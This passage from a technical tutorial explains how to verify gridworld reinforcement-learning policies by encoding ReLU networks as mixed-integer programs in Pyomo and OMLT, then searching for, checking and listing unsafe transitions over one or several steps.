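Sigmoid, softplus and tanh contain exponentials, so a network that uses them doesn't fit into a MILP and needs a nonlinear solver. Some popular reinforcement-learning libraries use tanh by default. Anyone who plans to search a policy this way should set the activation to ReLU before training, because changing it afterwards gives a different agent.

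OMLT's ONNX reader can be stricter than this list. An older version accepted dense layers, convolutions and reshaping, and stopped with an error at any other operation. Every dense layer needed a constant term, even if it was zero, and convolutions could not use padding. A separate subtraction or division in the file could stop the import, so it is better to fold normalisation into the weights. The reader did recognise log-softmax, but the documentation gives no constraints for it, so the export should end at the logits here too.

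OMLT can drop the biases (constant terms) of convolutional layers, which changes the policy if any of them are nonzero. Its older reader took the biases from the file, then built the layer without them and raised no error. A note on max pooling in the documentation says that OMLT does not support these biases, although the documentation's description of convolutional layers includes one. The user can train the policy without biases in its convolutions or rewrite each convolution as a dense layer. Rewriting is always possible because a convolution is a weighted sum in which many weights are equal and many others are zero, and the resulting layer is still manageable on a 10 by 10 grid.

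### The big-M encoding

A hidden neuron's output h = max(0, z) is not linear in its weighted input z. Suppose z always lies between two known numbers L and U, with L below zero and U above it. The big-M encoding adds a variable d that is either 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ z − L·(1 − d)
- h ≤ U·d

M is the traditional symbol for a constant large enough to switch an inequality off. Here −L and U play that role.

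If d is 1, the third inequality becomes h ≤ z. Together with h ≥ z, this gives h = z, so the neuron is on and passes z through. Since h ≥ 0, z must be at least 0. The fourth inequality becomes h ≤ U, which holds anyway.

If d is 0, the neuron is off. The fourth inequality becomes h ≤ 0, which together with h ≥ 0 gives h = 0, and h ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. The third inequality becomes 0 ≤ z − L, which again holds anyway.

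In both cases h equals max(0, z). Every z between L and U fits at least one case, so the encoding excludes no inputs. At z = 0 both cases apply and both give h = 0.

For the running example, z1 = x − y runs from −3 to 3 and z2 = x − y − 1 runs from −4 to 2. The inequalities are:

| First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|
| h1 ≥ 0 | h2 ≥ 0 |
| h1 ≥ z1 | h2 ≥ z2 |
| h1 ≤ z1 + 3·(1 − d1) | h2 ≤ z2 + 4·(1 − d2) |
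| h1 ≤ 3·d1 | h2 ≤ 2·d2 |

At (2,0), z1 = 2. Setting d1 = 0 would require h1 to be at least 2 and at most 0, so d1 must be 1, which makes h1 = 2. Similarly, z2 = 1 forces d2 = 1 and h2 = 1. Both logits match the original table.

### Computing L and U

The argument above works for any L and U that enclose z. Limits of −1,000 and 1,000 would be just as exact for this network, but they would weaken the relaxation and slow the solver. When d can be fractional, the third and fourth inequalities together let h rise to U·(z − L)/(U − L). At (1,0), z2 is 0 and the true h2 is 0. Limits of −4 and 2 let the relaxed h2 reach about 1.33, while limits of −1,000 and 1,000 let it reach 500. With a range that wide, almost any action can look best in the relaxation, so the solver discards few branches early. Limits that are too narrow are worse because they exclude real states.

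Interval arithmetic finds the limits with the least computation. To find U, the user takes each input's upper limit where the weight is positive and its lower limit where the weight is negative, adds up the products, and adds the neuron's constant. To find L, the user makes the opposite choices. For z1 = x − y this gives U = 3 − 0 = 3 and L = 0 − 3 = −3. After the ReLU, h1 lies between 0 and 3 and h2 between 0 and 2, which become the input limits for the next layer. In *MathOptAI.jl*, Dowson, Parker and Bent (2025) describe a Julia counterpart of OMLT that passes limits forward this way. They note that the limits are redundant in theory but often improve the solver's performance.

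This method treats the inputs of each neuron as independent, which makes the limits looser from layer to layer. Suppose the example network had another neuron with input z3 = 0.5 + 2·h2 − h1. Interval arithmetic combines the largest h2 with the smallest h1 and gives an upper limit of 4.5. But h2 is 2 only when x − y is 3, and h1 is then also 3, so z3 cannot reach 4.5.

Small linear programs take such links into account. For each neuron, the user maximises z and then minimises it, subject to the constraints for all earlier layers, with the 0-1 variables relaxed. The relaxation contains every real state, so its maximum cannot be below the true one. For z3 the results are:

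| Method | L | U |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −2.5 | 4.5 |
| Linear programs | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Exact range | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The linear programs can also use the constraints of the gridworld. Excluding the lava cell (3,0) from the current state added the constraint x − y ≤ 2, which lowers the upper limit of z1 to 2 and that of z2 to 1. Interval arithmetic cannot use this constraint because it treats x and y separately.

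Tightening the bounds L and U with linear programming requires solving two linear programs per neuron. Tjeng and colleagues reduce this work by starting with interval arithmetic and using slower methods only for neurons that could still be either on or off. OMLT stores L and U as mutable parameters, so the user can enter tighter values after OMLT has built the block.

Some neurons never switch. If L is at least 0, the neuron is always on, and the single equation h = z replaces the four inequalities. If U is at most 0, the neuron is always off, and h = 0. Neither case needs a 0-1 variable, and each neuron fixed this way halves the number of on-off patterns. For example, a neuron that computed ReLU(x + y) would always be on, since x + y is never negative in the grid.

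The second kind appears in the running example if the search covers only cells where x is at most y. The upper limits are then 0 for z1 and −1 for z2, so both neurons are off and the solver has nothing left to branch on.

OMLT's code creates a 0-1 variable for every ReLU, including those that never switch. This does little harm, because the limits leave such a variable with only one useful value, and the solver can usually fix it before it starts branching. For instance, if U is negative, d = 1 would require both h ≥ 0 and h = z < 0, which is impossible.

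### The convex hull and the partition encoding

Even with the tightest possible L and U, the big-M relaxation is looser than necessary because it bounds h using only the weighted sum z rather than the individual inputs. At (0,0), z2 is −1 and h2 should be 0, but the relaxation allows any value up to 1.

The tightest linear relaxation of a single neuron is its convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains every true combination of inputs and output. Anderson and colleagues studied these hulls for ReLU neurons in 2020. For h2, with x and y each between 0 and 3, the hull replaces the big-M upper limit with h2 ≤ 2x/3 and h2 ≤ 2(3 − y)/3. The table shows the highest value of h2 under each relaxation.

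| Cell | True h2 | Convex hull | Big-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| (2,0) | 1 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| (3,0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (3,3) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The hull is exact at the corners of the grid and tighter than big-M between them. But it is still a relaxation, and at (1,0) it allows an h2 of 0.67.

OMLT's partition encoding, which Tsay and colleagues proposed in 2021, lets the user choose a point between the two. It sorts a neuron's weights and splits the inputs into groups. Each group gets an extra variable, which equals the group's share of the weighted sum when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. The limits apply to each group separately, so the relaxation keeps some information about the individual inputs. With a single group, it is as loose as big-M. With one group per input, it reaches the convex hull. For h2, which has only two inputs, two groups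 are enough to produce the hull column in the table. (In OMLT's equations for this encoding, the 0-1 variable is 1 when the neuron is off, the reverse of its big-M convention.)

A finer split makes the model larger. Each group adds one variable and two two-sided inequalities to each neuron, so a layer of 100 neurons with 100 inputs each would need 10,000 extra variables to reach the hull.

Ceccon and colleagues report that one ReLU network needs 248 constraints under OMLT's complementarity encoding, 308 under big-M and 428 under partition. These counts are consistent with a network of 60 ReLU neurons that needs 4, 5 and 7 constraints per neuron, respectively, plus 8 for the rest of the model. The figure of 7 assumes that the partition encoding splits each neuron's inputs into two groups, and it counts a two-sided inequality as one constraint. An encoding with more constraints does not necessarily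 slow the search, because a tighter relaxation can reduce branching. In OMLT 1.0, the partition encoding worked only for dense layers.

### The complementarity encoding

The complementarity encoding uses neither a 0-1 variable nor the limits L and U:

- h ≥ 0
- h − z ≥ 0
- h·(h − z) = 0

The last line requires h = 0 or h = z, and the first two allow only the larger of these, so the encoding is as exact as big-M. However, it multiplies variables together, so the problem is no longer linear.

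It suits local nonlinear solvers such as Ipopt, which start from one point and use the slopes of the constraints to move towards a solution. If such a solver gets stuck, that is evidence only about the region around the point where it stopped, not the rest of the grid.

In the running example, suppose the solver starts at (0,3) and searches for any cell in which the agent goes up. Both neurons are off there, so small changes to x and y leave both logits unchanged. With no slope to follow, the solver may stop without an answer, even though the agent goes up at (1,0), (2,1) and (3,2). Ipopt also works only with continuous variables, so it could return a point between cells.

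A local solver can find a candidate counterexample, which the user must still check, but it cannot prove that none exists. A global nonlinear solver could use the same equations to determine whether one exists.

### Other embedding tools

Dowson, Parker and Bent compared five tools for putting trained networks into optimisation models, as of the start of 2026. They developed one of the five, MathOptAI.jl, which works with JuMP, a Julia modelling language similar to Python's Pyomo. The table gives the parts of their comparison that matter most for a gridworld policy.

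| Tool | Modelling language | Solvers | Layers | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMLT | Pyomo, JuMP | many | dense, convolution, max pooling | ReLU and smooth ones |
| MathOptAI.jl | JuMP | many | dense, convolution, max pooling | ReLU and smooth ones |
| gurobi-machinelearning | gurobipy | Gurobi | dense | ReLU |
| PySCIPOpt-ML | PySCIPOpt | SCIP | dense | ReLU and smooth ones |
| GAMSPy | GAMS | many | dense, convolution, max pooling | ReLU and smooth ones |

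All five have open-source code, but gurobi-machinelearning needs a commercial licence for Gurobi, and GAMSPy needs one for the GAMS language. Any of them would work for a small dense ReLU policy, so the choice depends mostly on which solver and modelling language the user already has.

The tools also differ in how they encode ReLU. PySCIPOpt-ML's *Mixed Integer Formulations* describes an alternative to big-M that writes h = z + s, where h and s are both at least 0 and at most one of them can be nonzero. When z is positive, s is 0 and h equals z, and when z is negative, s equals −z and h is 0. The "at most one" rule is called an SOS1 constraint, and a solver that supports it can branch on it directly, without needing L and U.

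MathOptAI.jl offers the same encoding as an option. By default, it writes a ReLU as the nonlinear equation h = max(0, z), which a MILP solver such as the open-source HiGHS cannot handle. HiGHS doesn't support SOS1 constraints either, so JuMP rewrites them with 0-1 variables, which requires bounds on the inputs. gamma-opt's *Formulation of NNs with the big-M approach* documents another Julia package, which follows Fischetti and Jo's version of big-M. This package accepts limits on the inputs, lets the user choose how to tighten the bounds, and returns the bounds it computed.

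MathOptAI.jl reached version 1.0 on 31 August 2026. *MathOptAI.jl v1.0 is released* (Dowson, Kof and Parker, 2026) describes three ways it can embed a network. The full-space form adds variables and constraints for every layer, as OMLT's big-M encoding does. The reduced-space form writes the whole network as one large nonlinear expression. In the gray-box form, the solver sends the network an input and gets back the output and its derivatives, which PyTorch can compute on a graphics processor. This form can handle networks with hundreds of millions of parameters, according to Dowson and colleagues, but global solvers cannot use it because they need the network's formulas, which it leaves out of the model. It could help to search for counterexamples in a policy too large for a MILP, but it could not prove that none exist.

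Version 1.0 also supports input convex networks, whose output is a convex function of the input. For these, the user can replace the equation h = max(0, z) with the two inequalities h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. These are the first half of the big-M encoding and set no upper limit on h. This works when the objective pushes h down to its true value, but a search for unsafe transitions has no such objective. In the earlier example with the lava at (2,0), the search should be infeasible, but with only these inequalities the solver could set h2 to 1 at (1,0). That would raise the logit for right to 2.5, against 1 for up, and the solver could return (1,0) as a counterexample that the real agent never produces.

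## Finding a single unsafe decision and checking it

Combining the constraints for the world and the network gives one problem, which is to find a legal state in which the agent's chosen action produces a forbidden transition. Marzari and colleagues call the analysis of single decisions step-wise verification and consider it the most mature kind of verification for reinforcement learning.

### The complete one-step problem

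The simplest approach is to run one search per action. For the action right in the four-by-four example, with lava at (3,0), the whole problem is:

- **Legal state:** x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 3, with x − y ≤ 2 (not in the lava) and x + y ≤ 5 (not at the goal).
- **Network:** the eight big-M inequalities for h1 and h2, with logit(right) = 0.5 + 2·h2 and logit(up) = h1.
- **Choice:** logit(right) ≥ logit(up).
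- **Move:** 3e ≤ x ≤ 2 + e, x′ = x + 1 − e and y′ = y, where e is 1 at the east edge.
- **Violation:** x′ = 3 and y′ = 0.

The Pyomo model m already contains x, y and the network block, so the user only has to add the rest:

```python
right, up = m.policy.outputs[0], m.policy.outputs[1]

m.not_lava = pyo.Constraint(expr=m.x - m.y <= 2)
m.not_goal = pyo.Constraint(expr=m.x + m.y <= 5)
m.choice = pyo.Constraint(expr=right >= up)

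m.e = pyo.Var(within=pyo.Binary)
m.edge_lo = pyo.Constraint(expr=3*m.e <= m.x)
m.edge_hi = pyo.Constraint(expr=m.x <= 2 + m.e)
m.into_x = pyo.Constraint(expr=m.x + 1 - m.e == 3)
m.into_y = pyo.Constraint(expr=m.y == 0)

m.obj = pyo.Objective(expr=0)
```

As in the earlier search by hand, the violation and legal-state constraints leave only (2,0), where the logits are 2.5 for right and 2 for up. The logit for right is higher by 0.5, so the choice constraint holds and (2,0) is a counterexample. The search for the action up is infeasible for any network, because no upward move ends in the bottom row.

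*SafeAdapt*, a 2026 paper on updating policies without losing their safety, calls a state safety-critical if at least one action in it is unsafe. The policy can break a one-step rule only in such a state, and here (2,0) is the only one. A larger world with boxes and guards may have far too many such states to list by hand, but the constraints still define them.

### The highest-logit condition

Requiring an action to have the highest logit takes one linear inequality for each other action. With four actions, a search for unsafe moves to the right needs three inequalities, which require the logit for right to exceed the logits for left, up and down. All three must hold at once, because if the logit for right exceeded only the logit for up, the agent might still go left.

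The opposite question, whether the agent could prefer a different action, is harder to encode. Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Deep Binary Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Verification*, tested whether small changes to a frame of an Atari game could change the agent's preferred action. A counterexample is any input for which some other action does at least as well. Encoding this takes extra 0-1 variables because any one of the other actions can meet the condition. Fixing the action in advance avoids these variables, turns r and u into constants, and simplifies the move rules.

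A single model can cover all actions if the 0-1 action variables switch the inequalities on and off:

- logit(right) − logit(up) ≥ −2.5·(1 − r)
- logit(up) − logit(right) ≥ −4.5·(1 − u)

When r is 1, right must beat up. When r is 0, the inequality only requires logit(right) to be no more than 2.5 below logit(up), which is always true because logit(right) is at least 0.5 and logit(up) is at most 3. The 4.5 is the upper bound on logit(right) minus the lower bound on logit(up). Searches over several steps need this form because the action can differ from step to step.

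For single decisions, the evidence on whether separate or combined searches are faster comes from images. A tutorial for MIPVerify, the Julia package that Tjeng and colleagues released with their paper, shows how to find the smallest change that makes a network classify a handwritten 7 as an 8 or a 9. Separate runs took 532 seconds for the 8 and 45 seconds for the 9, but a combined run took 24 seconds. Much of the saving presumably comes from searching for the smallest change. Once the solver has found a 9 at a distance of 0.046, it can ignore every 8 that is further away, and the nearest is at 0.104. A search that accepts any counterexample doesn't get this saving, so separate runs are a reasonable default for a handful of actions.

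### Ties and margins

The constraint logit(right) ≥ logit(up) also allows ties. When the two logits are equal, the real agent picks an action by some rule in its code, often whichever comes first in the list of actions. We can't exclude ties simply by changing ≥ to >, because MILP solvers don't accept strict inequalities.

No cell in the running example has a tie, but (1,0) would have one if the constant in logit(right) were 1 instead of 0.5, because both logits there would be 1. With the lava at (2,0), the search would return (1,0) as a counterexample. It would be a real one if the code lists right before up, and a false alarm otherwise.

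The usual way to rule out ties is to require a margin, as in logit(right) ≥ logit(up) + 0.001. MIPVerify's *Single Image* documentation page warns that ties are particularly likely when searching for the closest counterexample, which tends to lie exactly where the network's output changes from one choice to another. In one of its worked examples, MIPVerify returns an image with two logits of 4.56707. Requiring a margin of 0.001 separates them and increases the distance from the original image only from 4.6419 to 4.6433. The margin also protects against rounding, because solvers accept a constraint that fails by a tiny amount, often about one part in a million.

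However, an infeasible result proves less when the search requires a margin. With a margin of 0.6, the search in the running example is infeasible even though the agent walks into the lava at (2,0). It is better to search with no margin first. If that search is infeasible, the model has no violations, including tied ones. If it returns a tie, the user can search again with a margin of 0.001. If the second search is infeasible, only ties and near-ties remain, and running the real agent on them shows which action it takes.

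### Branch and bound on one cell

The case with lava at (2,0) shows how the solver reaches an infeasible result. The only candidate is the move right from (1,0), where z1 is 1, z2 is 0 and the true logits are 0.5 for right and 1 for up. The solver begins with the relaxation, in which d1 and d2 can be fractions.

Setting d2 to 2/3 lets h2 rise to its relaxed maximum of 1.33, which lifts logit(right) to about 3.17. Meanwhile logit(up) can stay at 1. Right looks possible, and the solver can't discard the problem yet. It splits on d2:

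- With d2 = 0, the limit h2 ≤ 2·d2 forces h2 to 0.
- With d2 = 1, the limit h2 ≤ 4·(1 − d2) forces h2 to 0.

In both branches logit(right) is 0.5. Since h1 cannot be below z1, logit(up) is at least 1 and the choice constraint fails. The solver discards both branches without splitting on d1 and, after solving three linear programs, reports that the problem is infeasible. A modern solver would probably not need to branch, because it would first simplify the problem and determine that x and y each have only one possible value.

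### What to optimise

With a constant objective, the solver stops at the first counterexample. Maximising the logit margin gives the clearest failure, and minimising the distance from a recorded state gives the nearest one. In the lecture *Optimization over trained surrogates*, Misener (2024), one of OMLT's developers, calls these three kinds of problem verification, optimal adversary and minimally distorted adversary.

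**Largest margin.** With several rivals, the user adds a variable t, requires t ≤ logit(a) − logit(b) for every rival b of the unsafe action a, and maximises t. The user can then drop the choice constraint, because the sign of the best t shows whether the policy ever chooses a. If the lava is at (2,0), the best t is −0.5, which means that a legal state allows the forbidden move, but the policy always gives another action a logit at least 0.5 higher. If the problem is still infeasible without the choice constraint, no legal state allows the forbidden move, whatever the policy prefers.

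The margin measures how strongly the network prefers the action, not how much harm the action does. The margin of 0.5 at (2,0) corresponds to a softmax probability of about 0.62 for right. Stepping into the lava would do the same harm if that probability were 0.99.

Finding the largest margin can take much longer than finding a positive one. Gurobi's *Adversarial Machine Learning* takes a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 50 neurons and looks for a small change that makes a 4 look like a 9. The relaxation first gave an upper limit of 2,456 on the margin. After 86 nodes of the search tree, the solver had found a solution with a margin of 9.4, while the proven upper limit was still 488. It stopped there, after about two seconds, because the example ends the run once the solver finds a solution with a margin of at least 0 or the upper limit falls to 0. Either result answers the safety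 question, except in an exact tie.

**Smallest distance.** A counterexample is more convincing when it is close to a state from a real episode. With coordinates, minimising the distance |x − x0| + |y − y0| takes two extra variables, one for each absolute value, each constrained to be at least as large as the difference and its negative. One 0-1 variable p per cell makes this simpler, because the user can compute each cell's distance to the nearest recorded state in advance, counting steps around walls if necessary, and minimise the sum of distance times p. In the running example, (2,0) is one step from both (1,0) and (2,1), which the agent visits on its normal run.

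Ceccon and colleagues give finding the nearest counterexample as a problem that OMLT can express and dedicated verifiers cannot. It is also often the slowest of the three problems to solve. When MIPVerify searched for the smallest change that would make a network classify a 7 as a 9, it found a first solution, at a distance of 36.9, within a second. It found the nearest one, at 4.64, after 39 seconds and took 73 seconds to prove that nothing was closer.

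A constant objective is therefore the best choice for a first run. The other objectives are worth the extra time once there is a failure to explain.

### Reading the solver's status

Pyomo's newer solver interface reports the termination condition (why the solver stopped) separately from the solution status (whether it found a solution), and the user needs both.

| Termination condition | Solution? | Meaning | Next step |
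|---|---|---|---|
| convergenceCriteriaSatisfied | yes | a candidate counterexample, if the choice constraint is in the model | check it |
| provenInfeasible | no | no violation in the model for this action | search the next action |
| maxTimeLimit | yes | a candidate, perhaps not the nearest or clearest | check it |
| maxTimeLimit | no | nothing settled | more time, or tighter L and U |
| infeasibleOrUnbounded | no | the solver simplified the problem before it could tell which | solve again with a constant objective |
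| unbounded | usually no | the objective can grow without limit | look for a variable without limits |
| locallyInfeasible | no | a local solver got stuck | treat as unsettled |

If the user has moved the choice constraint into the objective, a solution counts as a candidate only when its margin is positive. In that case, a run that reaches its time limit can still prove that no violation exists. Pyomo stores the best proven bound on the objective, and the proof holds if this upper bound on the margin is below 0.

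An unbounded result always means the model contains a mistake, because every quantity in a finite gridworld has limits. A typical cause is an objective that uses a variable not connected to the network. The combined "infeasible or unbounded" status is more common and usually harmless. It appears in a MIPVerify tutorial for a search that is infeasible, and an earlier version of that tutorial includes a reminder to handle both codes. Solving again with a constant objective resolves the ambiguity, because a constant objective can't be unbounded.

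For backward compatibility, Pyomo translates locallyInfeasible into the old code "infeasible", which it also uses for a proof of infeasibility. An older script that reads this code would treat a stuck run of the local nonlinear solver, Ipopt, as evidence of safety. The old interface could also obscure whether a solver had found a solution. In *Checking if the solver found a feasible solution or not* (2015), a thread on Pyomo's forum, a user reports getting identical codes from runs that hit the iteration limit, whether or not they had found a solution.

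By default, Pyomo copies the solver's values into the model during the solve call. According to Pyomo's *Future Solver Interface Changes*, the option load_solutions controls this. Setting it to False lets the script read the status first. Reading the status first matters when a script runs many searches on one model. If a new search finds nothing, the variables keep their old values, and the script might report the previous counterexample again.

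### Checking a counterexample

At this point we know only that the counterexample holds in the optimisation model. Four checks, done in this order, establish whether it also holds for the agent.

1. **Round the state.** Solvers return values such as 1.9999999 for whole-number variables. If a value is far from any whole number, someone forgot to declare the variable as an integer. Python's int() cuts off the decimals and would turn (1.9999999, 0) into (1,0), where the agent goes up, and a real failure would look like a false alarm. The function round() gives (2,0).
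2. **Rebuild the observation.** The user puts the simulator into this state and lets the simulator's own code produce the network's input. It should match the values of m.policy.inputs. Copying the solver's inputs instead would repeat any mistake in the links between state and network.
3. **Run the original network.** This means the trained PyTorch or Keras model, not the ONNX file. At (2,0) it should give 2.5 and 2, up to small rounding differences, and the agent's own selection code should pick right. The Gurobi example ends with this check. It restores the softmax layer and runs the classifier on the altered image, and the classifier does answer 9.
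4. **Replay the transition.** The simulator takes the chosen action, and the user compares the next state with the solver's and tests it against the safety specification. At (2,0) the agent should land on (3,0).

Checking in this order makes errors easy to locate. A mismatch in the observation points to the input links. If the observation matches but the logits differ, the cause is in the export or the network constraints. If the logits match but the next state doesn't, the move rules are wrong. Excluding the failed counterexample without fixing the mistake leaves it in the model, where it may also prevent the search from finding real violations.

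For the replay, the user must be able to set the simulator to any state, including the positions of boxes and guards and any counters that affect the rules. Many simulators can only reset to the start, so this may take a few lines of extra code. The user can't rely on playing the game up to the state, because nothing so far guarantees that the agent can reach it from the start.

### Listing all counterexamples

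A single counterexample doesn't show how widespread the problem is. To find another, the user adds a constraint that excludes the state just found and solves again. SECQUOIA's *3.3 Integer cuts*, a short Pyomo tutorial, gives the general form of this constraint for 0-1 variables. It adds up the variables that were 0 in the last solution and, for each variable that was 1, adds 1 minus that variable. The total must be at least 1, so at least one variable has to change.

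With one variable per cell, this reduces to p(2,0) = 0. If there is also a box, the constraint p(0,1) + b(1,1) ≤ 1 rules out having the agent at (0,1) and the box at (1,1) at the same time. A model that uses x and y needs the linked cell variables to express this constraint.

The constraint should include only the variables that describe the state. At (1,0) the second neuron's input is exactly 0, so d2 can be 0 or 1 without changing anything. If the constraint included d2, the solver could return the same cell twice.

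In the earlier variant with lava at both (3,0) and (2,1), the searches go as follows:

| Search | Excluded so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| right | nothing | (2,0) |
| right | (2,0) | (1,1) |
| right | (2,0), (1,1) | infeasible |
| up | nothing | infeasible |

The search for "up" has one candidate, the move from (2,0) to (2,1), but the agent prefers "right" at (2,0). The list is complete because the last search for each action was infeasible. If a search ends at a time limit, the list may be incomplete.

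Pyomo can automate the loop. Pyomo's *Generating Alternative (Near-)Optimal Solutions* describes the function enumerate_binary_solutions, which adds these constraints and lets the user choose which variables count when comparing solutions. It returns at most 10 solutions by default, so a list of exactly 10 is probably incomplete. A second function uses Gurobi's built-in solution pool. It has the same default limit, and one of its search modes is not guaranteed to find every solution.

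A complete list of counterexamples can take a long time to compute. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the unsafe inputs of one aircraft collision-avoidance network, while an approximate method covered about 91 per cent of them in 13 seconds. Those inputs are continuous, so the exact method has to describe regions instead of single states. A gridworld has a finite number of states, but adding boxes increases that number quickly, and the list can contain many near-copies of one mistake. The user can then exclude several states at once. For example, the constraint p(0,1) = 0 removes that agent position for every position of the box, which leaves one counterexample per cell.

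How many unsafe transitions to find depends on what the list is for. Marzari and colleagues suggest using the unsafe regions to collect training data there, to build a mechanism that keeps the agent out of them, or to estimate the remaining risk. A mechanism that blocks individual states needs the full list. For retraining, a few varied examples are enough to start with, because changing the weights makes the list obsolete and the search has to be repeated.

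## Searching for sequences of steps from a start state

The one-step search returned (2,0), but an agent that starts at (0,0) never reaches that state. It could enter (2,0) only by moving right from (1,0), but at (1,0) it moves up.

Step-wise verification can't detect this. Multi-step verification, as Marzari and colleagues define it, checks whether any run from a given set of start states can reach an unsafe state. It discards counterexamples that no run reaches, and it can verify rules about whole runs, such as a limit on the number of steps to the goal.

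### Unrolling the model

The most direct method is unrolling, which copies the network and the transition rules once per time step. Each step has its own state, neurons and action, and the transition rules link its state to the next one. The number of steps is the horizon T. For the four-by-four example, with the network definition loaded earlier, the whole search is:

```python
T = 3
m = pyo.ConcreteModel()
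m.x = pyo.Var(range(T+1), within=pyo.Integers, bounds=(0, 3))
m.y = pyo.Var(range(T+1), within=pyo.Integers, bounds=(0, 3))
m.r = pyo.Var(range(T), within=pyo.Binary)  # 1 = right, 0 = up
m.e = pyo.Var(range(T), within=pyo.Binary)  # 1 = at the east edge
m.n = pyo.Var(range(T), within=pyo.Binary)  # 1 = at the north edge
m.step = pyo.Block(range(T))
m.c = pyo.ConstraintList()

for t in range(T):
    m.step[t].policy = OmltBlock()
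    net = m.step[t].policy
    net.build_formulation(ReluBigMFormulation(definition))
    right, up = net.outputs[0], net.outputs[1]
    x, y, r, e, n = m.x[t], m.y[t], m.r[t], m.e[t], m.n[t]
    dx, dy = m.x[t+1] - x, m.y[t+1] - y
    for con in [
        net.inputs[0] == x, net.inputs[1] == y,
        right - up >= -2.5*(1 - r), up - right >= -4.5*r,
        3*e <= x, x <= 2 + e, 3*n <= y, y <= 2 + n,
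        dx >= 0, dx <= r, dx <= 1 - e, dx >= r - e,
        dy >= 0, dy <= 1 - r, dy <= 1 - n, dy >= 1 - r - n,
        x - y <= 2, x + y <= 5,             # episode still running
    ]:
        m.c.add(con)

m.c.add(m.x[0] == 0)                        # start
m.c.add(m.y[0] == 0)
m.c.add(m.x[T] == 3)                        # lava at step T
m.c.add(m.y[T] == 0)
m.obj = pyo.Objective(expr=0)
```

Each step needs two 0-1 variables for the ReLUs and three for the action and the edges, so this model has 15 over its three steps. A policy with two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs needs up to 128 per step for the network alone, or up to 2,560 over 20 steps.

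Few of these variables are free choices, because in a deterministic world the start state fixes everything that follows, apart from ties and neurons whose input is exactly 0. With 50 start states there are only about 50 runs, however many variables describe them. The relaxation is much less restricted because it allows fractional values such as r = 0.5. The agent can then move half a cell right and half a cell up, which gives the next copy of the network a position between cells. The relaxation gets looser with every copy, which makes searches over long horizons slow.

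Tighter limits L and U reduce the looseness, and they can be very tight for the early steps. After one step from (0,0), both of the agent's coordinates are at most 1. The second neuron's input, x − y − 1, is therefore at most 0 in the first two copies, so the neuron is off in both.

### Start sets and horizons

The model requires the agent to reach the lava at exactly step T, so the user has to solve it for T = 1, T = 2 and so on. From (0,0), it is infeasible for every T up to 6, the step at which the agent reaches the goal. To rule out longer horizons, the user can drop the two lava constraints and set T to 7. This problem is also infeasible, so no run from (0,0) lasts seven steps and the agent is safe at every horizon.

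Suppose the agent may start at (0,0), (1,0) or (2,0). This only requires changing the first start constraint to m.x[0] <= 2. At horizon 1, the solver returns a run that starts at (2,0) and moves into the lava. At horizon 2, the problem is infeasible because no move leads from these cells into (2,0) and the model excludes runs that have already ended. A user who tried only horizon 2 would wrongly conclude that the start set is safe.

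One search can cover all horizons up to T if the agent stays in place after a run finishes. The agent is then in the lava at step T if and only if it entered the lava at step T or earlier. In the running example, it is enough to apply the "still running" constraints only at the start, because the agent tries to move right at both (3,0) and (3,3) and the wall keeps it where it is. For other policies, the model needs an explicit rule that keeps the agent in place after a run finishes.

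On a finite grid, searching beyond a certain number of steps can't reveal any new failures. The shortest run into the lava never visits a cell twice, so on a grid with 14 non-terminal cells it takes at most 14 steps. But an empty 10 by 10 grid with one agent and one box has 9,900 possible states, and unrolling the network that many times is infeasible.

If there is only one start state and nothing is random, running the simulator once gives the same answer as the solver. Unrolling is worth the effort when there are many start states or when an action can have several outcomes.

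### How far solvers have unrolled policies

In 2018, Akintunde and colleagues analysed agents with MILP models that already covered several steps. The group's 2019 paper, *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, deals with agents whose recurrent networks carry memory from one step to the next. Three studies from the following years give an idea of how many steps solvers could handle.

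Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *OVERT*, unrolled controllers for continuous physical systems and solved the resulting mixed-integer problems with Gurobi. In one test, a pendulum started in a small range of angles and speeds, and its angle had to stay above about −0.22 radians for 25 steps. In another, a cart on a spring had to stay near its resting position for 15 steps. The solver proved both properties in under two minutes.

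Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, compared unrolling with their own method. They used an SMT solver, which handles logical combinations of linear constraints. One test used Racetrack, a grid-based driving game where crashing into a wall is unsafe, with 1,000 start states. The search found a three-step crash for each of three policies, in 37, 40 and 317 seconds. They then let it continue for up to 12 hours to see how many steps it could cover.

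In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) asked whether a policy for MountainCar always gets a weak car to the top of a hill within T steps. Their smallest network had a single hidden neuron.

| Study | System | ReLUs per copy | Horizon | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidrane and colleagues | pendulum | 50 | 25 | proved in 77 s |
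| Sidrane and colleagues | cart on a spring | 75 | 15 | proved in 79 s |
| Vinzent and colleagues | Racetrack | 32, 64, 128 | 12, 11, 7 | limit after 12 hours |
| Vinzent and colleagues | 8-puzzle, ignoring move costs | 32, 64, 128 | 7, 3, 0 | limit after 12 hours |
| Chang and colleagues | MountainCar | 1 | 38 | over 60,000 s beyond this |

The number of ReLUs doesn't determine the difficulty, since a network with one hidden neuron was harder to analyse than some with 50 or 75. The studies differ in solver, dynamics and start set, so we can't tell from the table which of these made the difference. Sidrane and colleagues did find that 0-1 variables from the network slowed their solver far more than those from the dynamics. If this carries over to gridworlds, the rules for walls and boxes add little solving time compared with the policy.

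### Propagating reachable sets

The user can compute where the agent could be after one step, then after two, and so on, instead of solving one large problem. Each calculation needs only one copy of the network. If the state consists of x and y, the solver finds the smallest and largest values each can take after the next step. These four numbers define a rectangle, which becomes the start set for the next calculation. If none of the rectangles up to a given step contains any lava, the agent is safe up to that step.

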